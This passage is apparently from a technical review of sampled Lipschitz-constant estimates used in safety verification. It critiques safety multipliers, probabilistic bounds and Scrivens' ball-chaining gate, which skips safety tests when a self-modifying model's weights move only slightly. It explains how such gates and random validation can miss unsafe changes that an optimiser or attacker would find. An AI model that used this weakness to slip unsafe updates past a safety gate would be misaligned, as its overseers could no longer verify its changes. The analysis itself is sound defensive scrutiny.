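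The method starts with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between evaluated points. It then finds the steepest slope of the model's average prediction within a box and multiplies that slope by two correction factors.

- The first allows for having little data. With N evaluated points it is 10<sup>1/N</sup>, or 1.26 for ten points, and it drops to 1 once the method has collected five batches.
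- The second starts at 1 and increases after violations. If a share ν of the latest batch violated the limit, the method multiplies the correction by 10<sup>ν</sup>. In 20 dimensions a batch has 12 candidates, so three violations raise the constant by a factor of 1.8, and 12 raise it tenfold.

After a batch without violations, the second correction is divided by 10<sup>1/d</sup>, which is 1.12 in 20 dimensions, but it never falls below 1. The method measures distances relative to its current sampling distribution, so the true constant changes as the search proceeds and an old correction may no longer be suitable.

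In the first experiment, which looked at the early phase of the search, more than 75% of runs in five dimensions evaluated no unsafe setting. In 20 dimensions, the method evaluated unsafe settings on two of the four test functions, but only in early iterations. Uchida and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian process having too little data.

The second correction can only respond to a violation that has already happened. A few violations may be acceptable when tuning a robot, if there are spare robots, but usually none are acceptable in medicine. The correction also depends on testing every candidate for safety. A system that accepts any weight change within a safe radius without testing it may never observe the violation that would have raised its constant.

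### Multipliers in use

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Arsenios Scrivens multiplies sampled estimates of the Lipschitz constant by fixed factors to decide how far a network's weights may move without a new safety test. The factor is 2.5 for small neural networks that control simulated robots and 5 for a language model with 7.6 billion weights.

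The table compares these factors with the others. The last column gives the kind of support that each source offers for its value.

| Source | Starting estimate | Multiplier or correction | Support for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lera and Sergeyev | Largest slope between neighbouring trials | 1.1 | A theorem that some value works, then calibration on test functions |
| Sergeyev and Kvasov | Constant of the gradient, from trial points | Above 1 | A theorem that some value works |
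| *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* | Largest slope between random points | Rounding up to a grid | A theorem for sufficiently many samples |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Density of observed slopes | Cutoff β of 0.01 or less | Calibration on functions of one variable |
| Knuth and colleagues | Fitted endpoint | 1.96 standard errors, adding about 1% to 6% | A theorem, if the tail assumption holds |
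| Uchida and colleagues, safe CMA-ES | Steepest slope of a Gaussian process | Starts near 1, rises up to tenfold per batch | Convention, with feedback from violations |
| Uchida and colleagues, supplying a constant to a rival method | Steepest gradient on a grid of 11<sup>d</sup> points | 1 | None |
| Scrivens, controllers | Largest slope over random and single-weight changes | 2.5 | Calibration, in a test that every factor passed |
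| Scrivens, language model | Finite-difference estimates | 5 | None |

The same multiplier can be larger than necessary for one starting estimate and far too small for another. A factor of 1.1 applied to a dense one-dimensional search may be safer than a factor of 5 applied to slopes in random directions through a million-dimensional space.

### A calibration test that every factor passed

Scrivens tested factors of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0, and varied the number of scenarios used to measure safety. Soundness, the share of tested weight changes inside the safe radius that really were safe, was 100% in every case. Scrivens recommends a factor above 2.

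The results don't support that threshold. A factor of 1.0, which leaves the largest observed slope unchanged, also scored 100%. If the test can't distinguish 1.0 from 4.0, it can't show that 2.5 is adequate or that 1.5 is too low. The raw estimate may already have been high enough, or the test may have been unable to detect an estimate that was too low.

The main validation in the paper suggests that such a test would probably pass however large the true constant was. For a controller with 240 weights, Scrivens estimated the constant from 250 random perturbations and 50 changes to single weights, then checked 200 random weight changes inside the ball. With a factor of 1.0, one of these 200 changes can be unsafe only if its slope exceeds all 300 slopes from the estimate. If the two sets of slopes have the same distribution, there is a 60% chance that none of the 200 changes has a larger slope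 than those 300. Even a change with a larger slope would be unsafe only if it were also big enough and pushed the robot's path towards an obstacle.

Larger factors make failure even less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the quantity that must stay within the margin is a single linear function of the 240 weights, and that its gradient points in no special direction. The largest of 300 observed slopes is then typically about a fifth of the true constant. Multiplying it by 2.5 gives about half the constant, so the radius is about twice as large as it should be. A step along the gradient would become unsafe about halfway to the edge of this ball, yet the chance that any of 200 random changes inside it is unsafe is below one in a trillion.

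Like random probing, random validation almost always misses the steepest direction. Repeating the validation with a new seed or thousands more draws hardly helps, because validation estimates how often a random change is unsafe, whereas a Lipschitz guarantee has to hold for every change, including those an optimiser would find.

One of Scrivens' later experiments made such directed changes by following an estimated gradient of the controller's performance. When obstacles were added to a robot arm's workspace, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. If the upper bound on the constant and the margin had both been correct, they would have ruled out these changes, so at least one was wrong.

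A more informative calibration needs a reference value that doesn't come from the same probes, such as the exact constant of a small network. In Jordan and Dimakis's comparisons, the largest of 1,000 sampled gradient norms was on average 56% to 70% of the exact constant, so the multiplier needed was between 1.4 and 1.8. A factor of 2.5 would have covered these averages, though individual networks may have needed more. Results from networks this small are also weak evidence about a language model. For one of Nazarov and colleagues' deeper networks, the known bounds imply that the multiplier needed could be as high as 4.6.

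The calibration should also include factors low enough to fail, because otherwise it can't locate the threshold. Supporting a claim of a high success rate takes many networks. If a factor chosen beforehand succeeds on all 20 networks tested, the failure rate on similar networks could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 networks without a failure.

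### What a justified multiplier must contain

The required multiplier is the true constant L divided by the sampled estimate L̂. Take the probe that returned the largest slope, L̂. Let D be the slope that an infinitely small step in the same direction would have given, and G the steepest slope at the same point. Then

$$\frac{L}{\hat L} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{L}{G}}_{\text{location}}\times\underbrace{\frac{G}{D}}_{\text{direction}}\times\underbrace{\frac{D}{\hat L}}_{\text{step}}.$$

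For the single probe of f(a, b) = 3a + 2b² with h = 0.5, this gives 5/2.44 ≈ 1.67 × 1.67 × 0.74 ≈ 2.05. The factor of 0.74 is below one because the long step raised the estimate. In practice none of the three factors is known, so a justified multiplier needs an upper limit on each.

For random probes of a single output, the direction factor grows with √d. Scrivens used the same multiplier of 2.5 for controllers with 84 to 17,408 weights, estimating each constant from 200 random perturbations and 20 changes to single weights. If we treat all 220 as random directions and aim for 95% confidence, the direction factor for a single output rises from 3.7 for the smallest controller to 53 for the largest. The factor is lower if a network has many outputs that are steep in different directions, but a constant multiplier still doesn't account for its growth with d.

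Computing the gradient reduces the direction factor to exactly 1 for a single output. For many outputs, twenty rounds of power iteration usually reduce it to about 1.2 or less. Combining 100 random slopes into an estimate of the gradient norm also reduces the factor to about 1.2.

A multiplier meant to cover steeper points that the samples missed must rest on an assumption about the function between the samples. The most direct assumption is a bound M on how fast the gradient changes. If every point lies within δ of a sample and the steepest sampled slope is G, the multiplier need not exceed 1 + Mδ/G. In the running example, M is 4 and the slope at the centre is 3, so a single sample at the centre justifies a multiplier of 2.33 on the ball of radius 1 and 1.13 on the ball of radius 0.1.

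This suggests choosing the neighbourhood and the safe radius together. For margin m, the largest radius R that the bound supports satisfies

$$R\,(G + MR) = m.$$

With m = 2.5, the solution is R = 0.5. The slope can't exceed 5 within that distance, so the justified multiplier is 5/3. One gradient is enough here if M is a true upper bound. An estimate of M from samples would need its own multiplier.

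A tail assumption can replace the curvature bound, but the resulting multiplier may be too small. For the network that sums 784 ReLUs, the fitted endpoint gives a multiplier of 1.07, but a multiplier of 1.71 is needed to reach the true constant. Without any assumption, the location factor has no upper limit.

The step factor is at most 1 + (Mh/2 + 2η/h)/L̂, where Mh/2 + 2η/h bounds the step error and η is the largest error in a computed output. This limit is about 1.1 for the example probe in bfloat16 at its best step size. Exact gradients also remove the step error, apart from rounding in the gradient itself.

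The safety multiplier is the product of these limits. For 100 random probes of a single output with 147,456 variables, the direction factor is 176. If the location factor were 1.8, as in the small networks, and the step factor were 1.1, the multiplier would have to be about 350. With gradients it would be 1.8, because only the location factor would remain. GPT-2 has 147,456 trainable weights in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, but neither multiplier is justified for it because nobody has shown that its location factor is at most 1.8.

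### What a larger multiplier costs

With a margin m, the safe radius is

$$\frac{m}{\mu\hat L},$$

so doubling the multiplier μ halves the radius. If fine-tuning moves the weights in a straight line and each new ball requires a new safety test, half the radius means twice as many tests. The number of accepted changes can fall much more sharply.

For example, Scrivens' controller with 240 weights had a margin of 0.326 and a multiplied constant of 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The 500 random changes in the main experiment were typically 0.0051 long, and all were accepted. Doubling the multiplier to 5 would have reduced the radius to 0.0037. In 240 dimensions, the lengths of such changes vary by only about 5%, so almost every one would have been too long. Making the changes smaller would restore the acceptance rate but slow down improvement.

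Uchida and colleagues also found that an overestimated constant slowed the early search on the simplest of their test functions. On one 20-dimensional function, safe CMA-ES needed almost twice as many evaluations as the methods without its protection.

A large multiplier can still give a radius close to the largest safe one. The radius depends on the product of the multiplier and the estimate, and random probes in many dimensions give a very low estimate. For a linear function of 147,456 variables and 100 random probes, a multiplier of 176 typically gives 1.24 times the true constant, so the radius is safe and only 19% smaller than the true constant would allow. A multiplier of 2.5 would make the radius 57 times too large.

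## What an estimated constant shows about behaviour in a neighbourhood

A sampled estimate of the local Lipschitz constant can prove that a claimed constant is too small, and it can sometimes show which of two models is more sensitive. Random samples can also put an upper bound on the fraction of the neighbourhood that violates a requirement, though they can't rule out violations. The estimate doesn't give a safe radius without a justified multiplier.

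### Refuting a claimed constant

A claimed Lipschitz constant is false if the slope between any two points in the neighbourhood exceeds it. Suppose someone claims that f(a, b) = 3a + 2b² has constant 3 on the ball of radius 1 around the origin, because 3 is its slope at the origin. Between (0, 0.9) and (0, 1), f rises from 1.62 to 2, a slope of 3.8, which disproves the claim. The test works however the pair was found and however many variables the function has. The claim and the test must use the same norms, and the excess must be larger than rounding could produce. Here the excess is 0.8, and rounding both outputs to bfloat16 could change the slope by at most 0.08.

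A radius can be safe even if the constant used to compute it is wrong. With a margin of 0.5, the false constant of 3 gives a radius of 0.167, and f stays below 0.5 within that distance. Showing that a radius is unsafe requires finding a point inside it where the network violates its requirement. Weng and colleagues used attacks to find such points for a quarter of the images they tested on Inception-v3.

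### Comparing fast and slow image generators

Comparing two models requires less accurate estimates than computing a safe radius, because an error that scales both estimates by the same factor cancels in their ratio. If random probes capture 1/140 of the steepest slope in each model, the ratio of the estimates equals the ratio of the steepest slopes. If they capture 1/140 in one model and 1/70 in the other, the ratio of the estimates is off by a factor of two.

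*Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) compares text-to-image models in this way. These models turn random noise into a picture step by step. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, the direction in which to change the current noisy image. Developers distil slow models, which take 28 or 50 steps, into fast ones that take one to four. Methods for making a model forget a concept such as nudity work less well on the fast models, and Ziv and Sharif wanted to know whether greater sensitivity to small changes could be a reason.

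One study added noise to 500 images, perturbed each noisy image in random directions, and kept the largest ratio of the change in the model's predicted velocity to the size of the perturbation. It did the same with random changes to the weights. The median ratio of the estimate for FLUX Schnell, a fast model, to the estimate for FLUX Dev, a slow one, was 4.78 for image perturbations and 4.37 for weight perturbations. For SD3.5 Turbo relative to SD3.5 Large, the ratios were 1.81 and 2.32. FLUX SCFM, a more lightly distilled version of FLUX Dev, gave ratios of 1.01 and 1.07 relative to FLUX Dev, so the method doesn't automatically make fast models look more sensitive.

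They then varied the number of directions and the perturbation size, which is given here relative to the length of the noisy image or of each block of weights.

| What they perturbed | Random directions | Relative size | Median ratio, Schnell to Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 4 | 0.001 | 4.70 |
| Image | 8 | 0.001 | 4.76 |
| Image | 16 | 0.001 | 4.79 |
| Image | 8 | 0.0001 | 4.88 |
| Image | 8 | 0.01 | 3.72 |
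| Weights | 8 | 0.001 | 4.45 |
| Weights | 8 | 0.01 | 4.44 |
| Weights | 8 | 0.03 | 4.09 |

Ziv and Sharif conclude from the first three rows that eight directions are enough. Eight are enough for this ratio, but the rows don't show that either estimate is close to its maximum. If the slopes in each model varied as widely between directions as they do for a single output, going from 4 to 16 directions would typically raise the largest slope by 44% in both models, and the ratio would stay the same.

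The individual estimates can also settle far below the maximum. The paper's formula takes the largest slope over the directions, while its appendix says the directions are averaged. An average over random directions settles quickly, but at the slope in a typical direction. The largest of a few slopes can also stay close to the typical slope if many directions contribute. For example, suppose a noisy image has 262,144 numbers and the Jacobian has 1,000 equal singular values, with the rest zero. The largest of 8 random slopes is then about 3% above the typical slope, and the largest of 16 is about 4% above it, but the steepest direction is 16 times as steep as the typical one.

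The ratio therefore mainly compares the models' sensitivity in typical directions. The steepest slopes could have a different ratio if one model concentrates its sensitivity in fewer directions. If the stable rank of Schnell's Jacobian were about 23 times that of Dev's (4.76 squared), their steepest slopes would be equal. For the SD3.5 pair, a factor of 3.3 would be enough. There is good evidence that the more strongly distilled models react more to random perturbations, but weaker evidence that they have larger Lipschitz constants, particularly for SD3.5.

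Ziv and Sharif also note that the absolute estimates change strongly with the perturbation size. If the network were nearly linear over these perturbations, the estimates would hardly change. A safe radius computed from one of them would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of perturbation size, even though the ratio is fairly stable.

Ziv and Sharif also didn't test the models under quite the same conditions, because they drew the noise level from each model's own schedule. The first, noisiest level makes up a quarter of a four-step model's schedule but only a fiftieth of a 50-step model's. The fast models are especially sensitive at high noise levels and the slow ones show the opposite trend, so part of the ratio may come from the schedules. Comparing the models at matching noise levels, as one of the paper's plots does for Schnell and Dev, avoids this problem.

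Sensitivity doesn't fully predict how well erasure works. After erasure with one standard method, a nudity detector flagged 5.7% of FLUX Dev's images, 8.4% of FLUX SCFM's and 17.9% of FLUX Schnell's. SCFM is about as sensitive as Dev, yet erasure worked less well on it. Ziv and Sharif don't claim their measurements give a complete causal explanation.

### A ratio of two lower bounds

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) use a similar ratio for functions that aren't neural networks in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*. In the simple control system they study, a task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each state, and a controller is a matrix K that turns the current state into an action. One function maps each task to its best controller when safety is ignored, and another maps it to the best controller under worst-case disturbances. If the second function has a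 larger Lipschitz constant, similar tasks can require very different safe controllers, which would make safe behaviour harder to learn from examples.

For systems with four state variables, each function's estimated Lipschitz constant was the largest ratio of controller distance to task distance over all pairs of 4,800 sampled tasks, about 11.5 million pairs. The estimate was consistently larger for the safe function than for the other function.

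Each estimate is a lower bound on its constant, so their ratio is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true ratio. Proving that the safe function has the larger constant takes a lower bound for the safe function and an upper bound for the other. Slutzky and colleagues prove such an upper bound for the function that ignores safety:

$$L_{\text{unsafe}} \le 2\,\|A\|\,\|B\|\,\|R^{-1}\|\left(1+2\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right).$$

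Here A describes how the state evolves by itself, B how actions affect it, and R how heavily actions are penalised. The bound requires ‖A‖ to be small enough. In one set of experiments, ‖B‖ was 0.5 and ‖R⁻¹‖ was 1, so the bound is 0.45 when ‖A‖ is 0.3. If a sampled pair of safe controllers has a slope above 0.45, the safe function must have the larger constant, unless numerical errors in the controllers explain the excess. If a pair of the other controllers has a slope above 0.45, that would mean there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

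They also prove that, with these settings, the true ratio is at least 0.243/‖A‖. This bound exceeds 1 only when ‖A‖ is below 0.243, and they tested values up to 0.4. For values of 0.243 and above, their evidence is the ratio of sampled estimates.

The sampling errors probably make that ratio too low. The more abruptly the safe function changes, the further estimates from pairs of distant tasks will fall below its true constant. Slutzky and colleagues also left out tasks for which they found no safe controller, and leaving out pairs can't raise the maximum. Numerical error could make the ratio too high, because they find each safe controller by an approximate search, and errors in that search could increase the slope between two similar tasks.

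These constants are less directly linked to learning. Neural networks trained to imitate the controllers had an average error of 1,266 on unseen tasks when the controllers were safe, compared with 14 when they were not. The paper also reports larger imitation errors for safe behaviour in a simulated drone and in a language-model agent that manages customer records, but it gives no Lipschitz constants for either.

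### What n samples without a failure show

Suppose a share p of the neighbourhood's volume violates a requirement. The probability that n independent, uniformly random points all satisfy it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

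If none of n sampled points fails, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of the volume fails. That limit is 1% for 300 samples and 3 in a million for a million samples. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If one of the n points fails, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n.

The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so the rule works as well for a billion weights as for two inputs. But the samples must come from the distribution that the claim is about. For example, uniform samples from a high-dimensional ball provide little evidence about perturbations much shorter than its radius. The requirement being tested must also be fixed beforehand.

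A version of the rule applies to the largest value in a sample. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, take it from work by Wilks in 1942. Consider the level that a share R of the points stay below. All n samples fall below that level with probability Rⁿ. With confidence ψ, at least a share R of the neighbourhood therefore has values no higher than the sample maximum if

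$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\psi)}{\ln R}.$$

If the sampled values are gradient norms, 299 samples are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the slope is no higher than the largest sampled norm on at least 99% of the neighbourhood's volume.

The largest observed slope may still not be a Lipschitz constant for that 99%, because the segment between two points with low slopes can cross a narrow steep region, such as one of the ramps in Goodfellow's staircase. It is better to check whether the output at each sampled point meets the requirement, and apply the 3/n rule to those results.

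### Why a tiny failing share can matter

The 3/n rule shares a weakness with Scrivens' random validation tests, because an attacker or an optimiser doesn't choose points at random. Suppose a linear function of 147,456 variables violates its requirement once the input moves a tenth of the ball's radius along the gradient. The failing points make up less than 10<sup>−320</sup> of the ball's volume. A billion random samples would almost certainly all pass, and the resulting limit of 3 in a billion on the failing fraction would be correct, but an optimiser that follows the gradient would soon reach the failing points.

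The 3/n rule can cover other ways of choosing points if they don't differ too much from uniform sampling. If no region is more than c times as likely as under uniform sampling, the failure rate is at most c times the failing share. A process that samples uniformly from one half of the ball has c = 2, so the limit becomes 6/n. For steps within 60° of the gradient in 147,456 dimensions, c has more than 9,000 digits, so the limit is useless.

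### PT-LiRPA

Marzari and colleagues use random sampling inside a method that normally gives certified bounds. Linear relaxation, or LiRPA, first finds a range for each ReLU's input over the neighbourhood. If this range runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the ReLU's output can't lie above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Replacing every ReLU with such lines gives linear bounds on the network's output. The certified ranges are often too wide, which makes the final bounds loose. Their method, PT-LiRPA, replaces these ranges with the smallest and largest inputs each ReLU receives over random samples.

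It comes with two guarantees. The first uses Wilks's rule and says that, with confidence ψ, the linear bound holds for at least a share R of the neighbourhood. For a network with m neurons, each neuron needs its own set of

$$n' \ge \frac{\ln(1-\psi^{1/m})}{\ln\!\left(1-(1-R)/m\right)}$$

samples. With R = 0.999 and 99% confidence, this is about 24,000 for four neurons and 138 million for 10,000 neurons.

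The second guarantee covers every point in the neighbourhood. It widens each sampled range by an amount calculated from the gaps between the range's most extreme values, so it depends on an extreme value assumption about the tail. Another correction in the paper needs no tail assumption, but it requires knowing the Lipschitz constant, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

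Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs and four ReLUs, using 10,000 samples.

| Method | Range of the output |
|---|---|
| Exact | −33 to 18.89 |
| Smallest and largest sampled output | −32.82 to 18.8 |
| Sampled outputs with the tail correction | −34.02 to 18.83 |
| Certified linear relaxation | −42 to 24.3 |
| PT-LiRPA with sampled ranges | −34.4 to 24.23 |
| PT-LiRPA with the tail correction | −34.91 to 24.3 |

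Both PT-LiRPA ranges contain the exact range, and their lower ends are much closer to the exact lower end than the certified range's is. But the tail correction alone misses the true maximum. It also falls short inside the network, where the first ReLU's input can reach 7 but the corrected range ends at 6.99. The final bounds are still correct, probably because the linear relaxation adds enough slack. These errors are small, but they occurred with only two inputs and 10,000 samples, a setting where sampling works well.

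The paper says that 10,000 samples give at least 99% confidence for 99.9% of the neighbourhood in this example. But its own formula gives only about 71% confidence for four neurons with 10,000 samples each.

In larger experiments, PT-LiRPA at 99% confidence or more gave robustness radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. Part of such a gain can come from tighter ranges, and part from ignoring rare failures that worst-case methods must include. Ignoring those failures may be acceptable if the concern is random sensor noise. Against an attacker, the first guarantee has the same weakness as the 3/n rule, and the second is only as reliable as its tail assumption.

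### Probabilistic Lipschitz analysis

Another approach replaces the uniform distribution on a ball with a model of realistic inputs. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, call a network probabilistically Lipschitz if

$$P\big(\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le k\|x-x'\| \;\big|\; \|x-x'\|\le r\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon,$$

where x and x′ are independent draws from the input distribution. The condition covers random pairs of similar inputs, such as two similar handwritten digits, and allows a share ε of these pairs to violate the bound.

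Their algorithm, PROLIP, doesn't estimate the constant by sampling. It assumes that a generative network turns normally distributed random numbers into realistic inputs.

1. Choose a box of possible values for the random numbers.
2. Push the box through the generative network with interval arithmetic, which gives a larger box containing every input it can produce.
3. Compute a certified upper bound on the tested network's Lipschitz constant over that input box, with a method based on FastLip.
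4. Calculate the probability that two independent draws both land in the original box.

A random pair then satisfies the certified bound with at least the probability found in the last step. The bound accounts for any narrow spike inside the box, because the third step covers every point.

A search has to combine many boxes to prove the property for the whole distribution. Mangal and colleagues only sketch this search and leave open how to choose the boxes. The search stops once the pairs it has proved to be both close and within the bound have a total probability of 1 − ε. As they point out, reaching that total can be impossible even if the property holds. For example, the total can never reach 90% if only 20% of random pairs are close.

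PROLIP also counts only pairs of inputs that land in the same box. With 100 equally likely boxes, that is 1% of pairs. If the boxes don't overlap, then to count 90% of pairs, one box must hold at least 90% of the probability, and all inputs from that box must be within r of one another.

Even a completed proof would give little assurance against attacks. The generative model may be extremely unlikely to produce an adversarial image, so the image can belong to the share ε that the definition ignores. The proof also applies to the generative model's inputs, which may differ from those the network receives in use.

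### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee for a function averaged over random noise, as with Chen and colleagues' averaged safety scores. To apply it to inputs, let f be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and let F(x) be the average of f(x + σε), where each entry of ε is standard normal. The slope of F in a unit direction u is

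$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon\cdot u)\big].$$

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses the same identity to train a language model without computing gradients. The expression reaches its maximum, 1/(√(2π)σ), when f is 1 wherever ε·u is positive and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues used this value as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of such an average. The bound holds even if f is discontinuous.

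We still have to estimate F at the starting point, but sampling does this well because F is an average. If all n noisy copies get the correct label, the 3/n rule shows that F is at least about 1 − 3/n at 95% confidence. A sharper version of the slope bound then guarantees that F stays above one half within a distance σΦ⁻¹(1 − 3/n) of the starting point, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This distance is 2.7σ for 1,000 samples and 4.5σ for a million.

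The guarantee applies to the averaged function, not to f itself. For example, f could be 1 everywhere on a line except within 0.001 of the point 0.01, where it is 0. With σ = 1, the average at the origin is about 0.999 and stays above one half within a distance of about 3, but f is 0 at a distance of 0.01.

Getting the guarantee therefore requires using the averaged classifier, which means running the network on many noisy copies of every input. A similar guarantee for changes to a language model's weights would require combining the outputs of many perturbed models.

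### From logits to text

Even a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant may be for the wrong output. People care about the text a language model produces, but the easiest outputs to bound are its internal activations or its logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token.

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so the text can change abruptly when two logits cross. A bound on how far the logits move can still guarantee that the text stays the same. Suppose a change to the weights moves no logit by more than c. The first token stays the same if its logit leads the runner-up's by more than 2c. The model then chooses the second token after the same beginning, so the same condition applies to it, and so on to the end of the reply.

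The smallest lead in the reply therefore determines the safe radius. If 1% of tokens have a lead below 2c, and the leads are independent, a 500-token reply has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one such token. For most long replies, such a guarantee would cover only very small weight changes.

Requiring the output token to stay the same throughout the neighbourhood would be stricter than necessary, since a different token may be a harmless synonym. But a different token may also turn a refusal into compliance, and the size of the logit change doesn't distinguish the two cases.

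*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* bounds the change in the unsafe rate of randomly sampled replies by an assumed local Lipschitz constant times the distance the weights have moved. The paper doesn't estimate the constant, and it says the bound is not a safety certificate, because it restricts improvement as much as deterioration. For example, a bound tight enough to rule out a 5-point increase would also have ruled out the improvement from the paper's own training method, which lowered one model's unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%.

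The paper also gives a bound that uses the probabilities of replies directly. If κ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' reply distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, the models' unsafe rates differ by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of 10 percentage points. Divergences add up over the tokens of a reply, so 0.0001 per token over 500 tokens allows a difference of 16 points.

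This bound applies only to the prompts and instructions on which someone measured the divergence. In the paper's comparison method, training kept the divergence small when the model's prompt included a safety instruction. This small divergence doesn't limit how much training can change the model's behaviour without the instruction.

### Distances between prompts

A similar problem arises when one estimates a language model's Lipschitz constant on a ball around a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. Almost no point in that ball corresponds to text. If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token's embedding, the original prompt is the only one in the ball that a user could type. A steep slope elsewhere in the ball may then have no effect on any real conversation.

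A prompt with nearly the same meaning can also be far outside the ball. Adding a word at the beginning moves every later token to a new position, so the distance between the two sequences of embeddings can be large. A bound on a small ball doesn't cover this common kind of change. The ball is more relevant to an attacker who has the model's weights and can feed in arbitrary vectors instead of text.

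One can sometimes check every small edit to a prompt without using a Lipschitz constant. A 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens give about two million prompts that differ in one token, few enough to run through a small model. Allowing two replacements gives about 1.9 trillion, which is too many to check, so one has to use sampling or a targeted search.

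## A case: accepting changes to language models on an estimated constant

In two 2026 preprints, Scrivens proposes a gate that lets people who fine-tune a model repeatedly skip the safety test after most updates. The gate accepts new weights without a test if they lie within a safe radius of weights that have already passed one. Scrivens tried it on simulated robots and on two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights. For the language models, the guarantee depends on estimated Lipschitz constants with a safety multiplier of 5.

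Both preprints have a single author, and the Zenodo record of *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* lists him as an independent researcher. The record contains a PDF but none of the scripts or logs that the paper mentions, so the checks below rely on the published numbers.

### The gate and the case for it

Each ball is centred on tested weights θ₀ and has the usual safe radius, m/L. For a robot controller, the margin m is the smallest distance between the robot's path and an obstacle over a fixed set of tasks, and L limits how far the path moves per unit of weight change. In the main experiment, the distance check took 0.01 milliseconds and the full simulation took 410 milliseconds. To move beyond one ball, the system runs the full test at a new point and draws a new ball around it. Scrivens calls this ball chaining.

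Scrivens presents the gate as an alternative to classifiers that predict whether a change is safe. If a system modifies itself indefinitely, the gate's false-acceptance rates should have a finite sum over all steps, and the rates at which it accepts safe changes should have an infinite sum. Scrivens proves that no classifier meets both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap in a certain sense and the permitted error falls as a power of the step number. All 18 classifiers tested on a controller with 240 weights failed. A ball that contains only safe weights passes because its false-acceptance rate is zero.

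However, the theorem covers every rule that accepts or rejects changes, including the ball gate. Its conclusion doesn't apply to the gate only because the ball breaks the overlap assumption, which says that any region with no unsafe changes contains a zero share of the safe ones. A proof that L is large enough would identify a region where this assumption fails. Without that proof, the gate is a distance threshold with an unknown error rate.

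Scrivens accepts much of this. The preprint makes its guarantee for large models conditional on the estimated constants being valid upper bounds, which it calls "a falsifiable engineering question, not a mathematical necessity". Scrivens also says that the Qwen experiment tests the mechanism and not the adequacy of the safety test, and lists the absence of adversarial weight changes as a limitation. But for controllers with up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens calls the guarantee unconditional, because analytical bounds replace the estimates.

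### Estimated and analytical constants for small controllers

Scrivens reports both kinds of constant for seven controllers. The printed estimates appear to include the multiplier of 2.5. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the factor by which such an estimate would typically fall short if the output were a single linear function of the weights and all 220 probes were random directions.

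| Weights | Estimated constant | Analytical constant | Analytical / estimated | Shortfall for a linear output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 240 | 11.16 | 141.1 | 13 | 2.1 |
| 768 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 60 | 3.8 |
| 2,688 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 203 | 7.0 |
| 5,760 | 7.19 | 2,223 | 309 | 10 |
| 9,984 | 6.04 | 4,221 | 699 | 14 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 769 | 18 |

The estimates stay between 6 and 11 while the number of weights grows 207-fold. The true constant could still be growing, because random probes of a linear output would give a flat series like this if the constant grew in proportion to √d. Under that model, the true constant would be about 10 for the smallest controller and 150 for the largest. Underestimation would then explain a factor of 18 in the last row, and slack in the analytical constant would explain the remaining factor of 43.

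The model is crude. A robot's path has many outputs, so random directions may give better estimates than the last column suggests, while location error would make the estimates worse. The two causes can't be separated using the published numbers. Scrivens calls an analytical constant of 112 for a 240-weight controller 13 times too conservative, but that figure comes from dividing 112 by a sampled estimate of about 8.6, so it is right only if the estimate is.

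An unconditional guarantee would cover only the much smaller ball given by the analytical constant. For the largest controller, the radius is 0.00003 with the analytical constant and 0.024 with the estimated one. The mutation sizes that Scrivens reports fit the larger balls, since in every row the standard deviation per weight times √d equals the radius from the estimated constant. To fit the analytical balls, the mutation size would have to shrink by a factor of about 4,200 from the smallest controller to the largest, instead of 38.

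The main experiment also used an estimated constant. With the same margin and a constant of 112, its radius would have fallen from 0.0073 to 0.0029, and the gate would have rejected nearly all of the 500 changes it accepted.

### What the sensitivity equation bounds

The analytical constants in the table come from a sensitivity equation. Suppose the state x of the robot and its controller follows dx/dt = g(x, θ). Its derivative with respect to the weights, S = ∂x/∂θ, then satisfies

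$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\,S + \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}.$$

Solving this along the path gives the exact derivative for one weight vector. If that vector is θ₀, the result is the slope at the centre of the ball. It has no direction error, but the slope may be larger elsewhere in the ball.

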